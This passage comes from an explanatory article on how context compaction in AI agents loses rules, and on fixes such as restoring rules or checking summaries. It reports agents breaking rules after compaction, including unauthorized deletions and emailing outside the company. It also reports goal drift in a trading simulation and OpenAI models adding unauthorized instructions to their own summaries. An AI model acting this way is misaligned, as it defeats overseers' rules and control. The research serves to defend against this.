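Salle and colleagues also varied the token count that triggered compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect.

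The rules fared worse than the scores. ProgramBench's three rules are that the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. They appear only once, in the first message. Although the summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

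| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The rise in rule loss between the first summary and the thirtieth probably overstates how fast any one agent loses rules. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the most rules but compacted only about five times per run at the lowest setting, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

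Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. They found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second judge from another company found more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%) but the same broad pattern.

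When a summary drops a rule, the likely reason is that the summarizing model keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, and the agent can continue without knowing what it must avoid. If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can still find it in the code. But an instruction to leave a file alone produces no code, and an untouched file looks the same whether the user protected it or the agent never needed it. Saving the full history to disk would preserve the instruction, but the agent has little reason to search for a rule it doesn't know is missing.

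### Do lost rules lead to violations?

Salle and colleagues did not find clear evidence that dropping a rule from the summary made agents break it more often. On ProgramBench, they excluded runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction, then checked each rule after each summary. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 missing rules (0.6%) before the next compaction or the end of the run, compared with 3 of 1,040 rules that were still in the summary (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Either difference could easily be due to chance.

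The timing also rules out compaction as the cause of many violations. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. Most violations by the GPT models came after a summary had omitted the rule, but their summaries omitted most rules, so the same pattern would appear even if the omissions had no effect on violations.

Violations may have been rare because the agents seldom had a reason to break the missing rules. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents that did have a reason. Each session started with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did enough other work to trigger compaction, and received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule.

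Across seven models, agents never broke a rule while the full history was in view, but they did in 30% of sessions after compaction summarized that history. Chen examined 81 sessions more closely and found that agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where it did not. Agents that had never received the rule took the same actions 47% of the time, so losing a rule was almost as bad as never having had it. Chen also edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1, which took the prohibited action in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back.

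Company-specific rules were the most vulnerable to compaction. It raised violations of rules such as a spending limit by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, by only 6. Training already makes models reluctant to break general safety rules, but they can learn a company's spending limit only from the context.

Whether an agent broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar contrast in another set of tasks, with violation rates of 0% when summaries kept the constraints and 87% when they omitted them.

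These tests were designed to tempt the agent, so their rates are weak evidence of how often violations happen in ordinary work. But they show that a missing rule can cause a violation. Salle and colleagues' results suggest that the opportunity to break a rule may come up rarely, which makes the loss of that rule harder to notice.

### Why estimates of rule loss differ

Published estimates of how many rules survive compaction range from under a fifth to more than nine-tenths.

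| Test | Text before the first summary | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | At least 160,000 tokens | 69% after one summary, 36% by the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Varied | 81% in the next summary |
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly about 100,000 tokens | 17% after one summary |
| Zahn and Chana | 23,000 characters | 91%, 62% and 46% after one, two and three summaries |

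The 17% comes from CONPACT, a benchmark built by Wang and colleagues, which Salle and colleagues call COMPINT. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into long histories of chat, tool use and online research, usually in the first message. The rest of the history was mostly unrelated to the constraint. The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarize, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and both retained almost none of the constraints. Several of the summarizing models were also small. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the history and the prompt.

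Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, set an easier test. They mentioned 20 project constraints during an 88-turn conversation, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 and retrying a failed request seven times. The conversation was only about 6,000 tokens long, and the constraints were among the project decisions it discussed, so a summary would naturally include many of them. A Claude model kept 91% of the constraints in the first summary.

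Length seems to explain much of the difference. When Wang and colleagues shortened their tool-use histories to 10,000 tokens, the best summarizer kept about 90% of the constraints, a share similar to that in Zahn and Chana's first summary. The type of constraint also matters. Instructions about how to work were the least likely to survive in CONPACT, while many of Zahn and Chana's constraints were technical values that describe the product.

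Even in the easier test, repeated summaries lost a lot of information. The second summary kept 68% of what the first had kept, and the third kept 74% of what remained. Each later compaction can only discard more (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Zahn and Chana also made each summary shorter relative to the original, so their results do not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a tighter length limit.

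### Losing the place in a task

A summary can keep the facts and rules but fail to make clear what the agent has already done. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on 147 AppWorld tasks in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. The agent can look up information in the simulated apps again, so it may be able to recover a fact lost from its context.

With limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, deleting the oldest messages worked as well as using summaries, or slightly better. This suggests that lost facts were not the main problem. If they were, summaries should have helped much more than deletion. Summaries were better only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

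Min and colleagues suggest that the order of recent actions and results helps an agent keep its place, and that a summary makes this order less clear. In one test, they sampled agents' next action when the agents were about to finish a task, using different versions of the history. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, agents stopped 44.6% of the time with a summary, 77.2% with only the most recent messages, and 66.6% with the full history.

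They also restarted agents from 590 compaction points, some with the recent messages intact and others with the new summary. Agents with the summary attempted more actions that the apps rejected, starting with the next step, and soon began to repeat earlier actions. Someone unsure whether they took a pill may likewise take another. An agent that loses track of what it has done could book the unloading crew twice without breaking any of its rules.

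### When the rule is still in view

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window, or follow an instruction that appears only in a summary. An engineer can tell these failures from a lost rule by comparing the summary with the original instructions. Restoring a rule doesn't help an agent that already has it and ignores it. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13, and in those 13 the agent disobeyed the rule even though it had just read it.

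Researchers have studied this failure mainly as *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, introduced a stock-trading simulation in which agents face pressure to abandon their goal. Every agent tested drifted to some degree. The report links this drift to the agents' growing tendency to copy patterns as the context fills up.

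Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent's instructions told it to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − B) / T

where G is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and T is the total budget. An agent with its whole budget in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1.

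GPT-4o-mini, an old model, drifted from its goal, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many of them drifted too, even though the original goal was still in their instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal after taking over. Versions that reasoned before acting generally resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

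Some models recognised the right goal without fully acting on it. In a version where the goal changed partway through, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks the earlier agent had bought. Part of the drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when explicitly instructed to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

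These tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and did not involve compaction. Still, they show a risk of keeping the raw record, because an accurate history of bad decisions can lead the next agent to continue them, much as models did worse when they could see their own earlier lessons. Deleting the history would also cause problems, since the agent needs to know which stocks it owns.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training for better recall of instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI does not say how much of the problem came from compaction and how much from models failing to follow instructions that were still in their context.

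### Instructions that a summary adds

Summaries can also create rules or widen the task. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session in which the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere, so the agent did, and the program stopped working. Only about a tenth of the failures in the study involved a detail that the summary had added or changed. The rest came from omissions.

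According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models had added unauthorized instructions to their summaries during training and had sometimes followed them afterwards. An added instruction looks to the agent like one of the user's requests, and so do many of the unsupported to-do items that source-judged compaction deletes.

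### Keeping rules in view

Asking the summarizing model to preserve constraints is not enough. Salle and colleagues' prompt already included that request. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically to preserve constraints, which helped, but fewer than 40% of them survived in long chats.

A more reliable method is to keep rules out of the summary and put the original wording back after each compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell from 30% to zero across all seven models, and the restored rules added about 47 tokens. Chen also reports stress tests in which a simple version of the method failed. Some products already do something similar. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file, and many agent frameworks preserve the system message, where developers put their instructions. In Chen's tests with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was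 in a preserved system message, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message.

This works best for rules that exist before the task starts. If the manager adds a rule halfway through a conversation, the software has to recognise it as a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of constraints. When models had to choose between two answers, one of which obeyed the constraint, they chose correctly about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, which is close to guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Reading 100,000 tokens of history took at most 13 seconds.

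The list needs updating when a user withdraws a rule or allows an exception. The basic method only adds constraints, so a withdrawn rule could stay in force. It also reads only what users write, so it would miss a rule that the agent finds in a policy document.

Zahn and Chana stored each constraint in a database instead, and retrieved all 20 correctly after every round of compaction. But they were testing their own system, and a database helps only if the agent looks up the right entry. An agent that has forgotten the client's ban on a piece of software has no reason to check for one before installing it. Attaching a short list of rules to every context avoids this prospective memory problem. For a long list, software could automatically search for relevant rules before each important action.

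Checking the summary before using it catches other errors. Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, lets the agent continue from the full history while a model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent relied on in its next few steps, and the system repairs it if necessary. In tests with two fairly small models, this raised success on coding and web-browsing tasks by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. But the check covers only a few steps, so it could miss that the summary dropped a rule the agent needs an hour later.

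Training can improve summaries too. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, trained a small Qwen model to behave after compaction as it would have with the full history. The training penalises the difference

D(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history))

where π gives the probability of each possible next token and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The software also keeps the original task instruction after each compaction. Compared with training on task success alone, this raised scores by 4.6 points on a research benchmark and 4.3 points on a coding benchmark. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether rules survived, and a lost rule would affect the penalty only if it changed what the agent did before the next compaction.

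Users can help by stating a rule directly, calling it important and repeating it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on tool-use histories, one summarizer kept 38% of constraints when they were marked as important, up from 24% when they were not, but it still left out most of them.

Software can enforce some rules so that the agent doesn't have to remember them. If the booking system rejects orders for a crew until the manager approves them, the agent can't book one without approval, even if the rule is missing from every summary. This works for actions that software can recognise, such as deleting a file or spending money. A rule such as "don't promise the customer a delivery date" depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, so the agent still needs the rule in its context when it writes the message.
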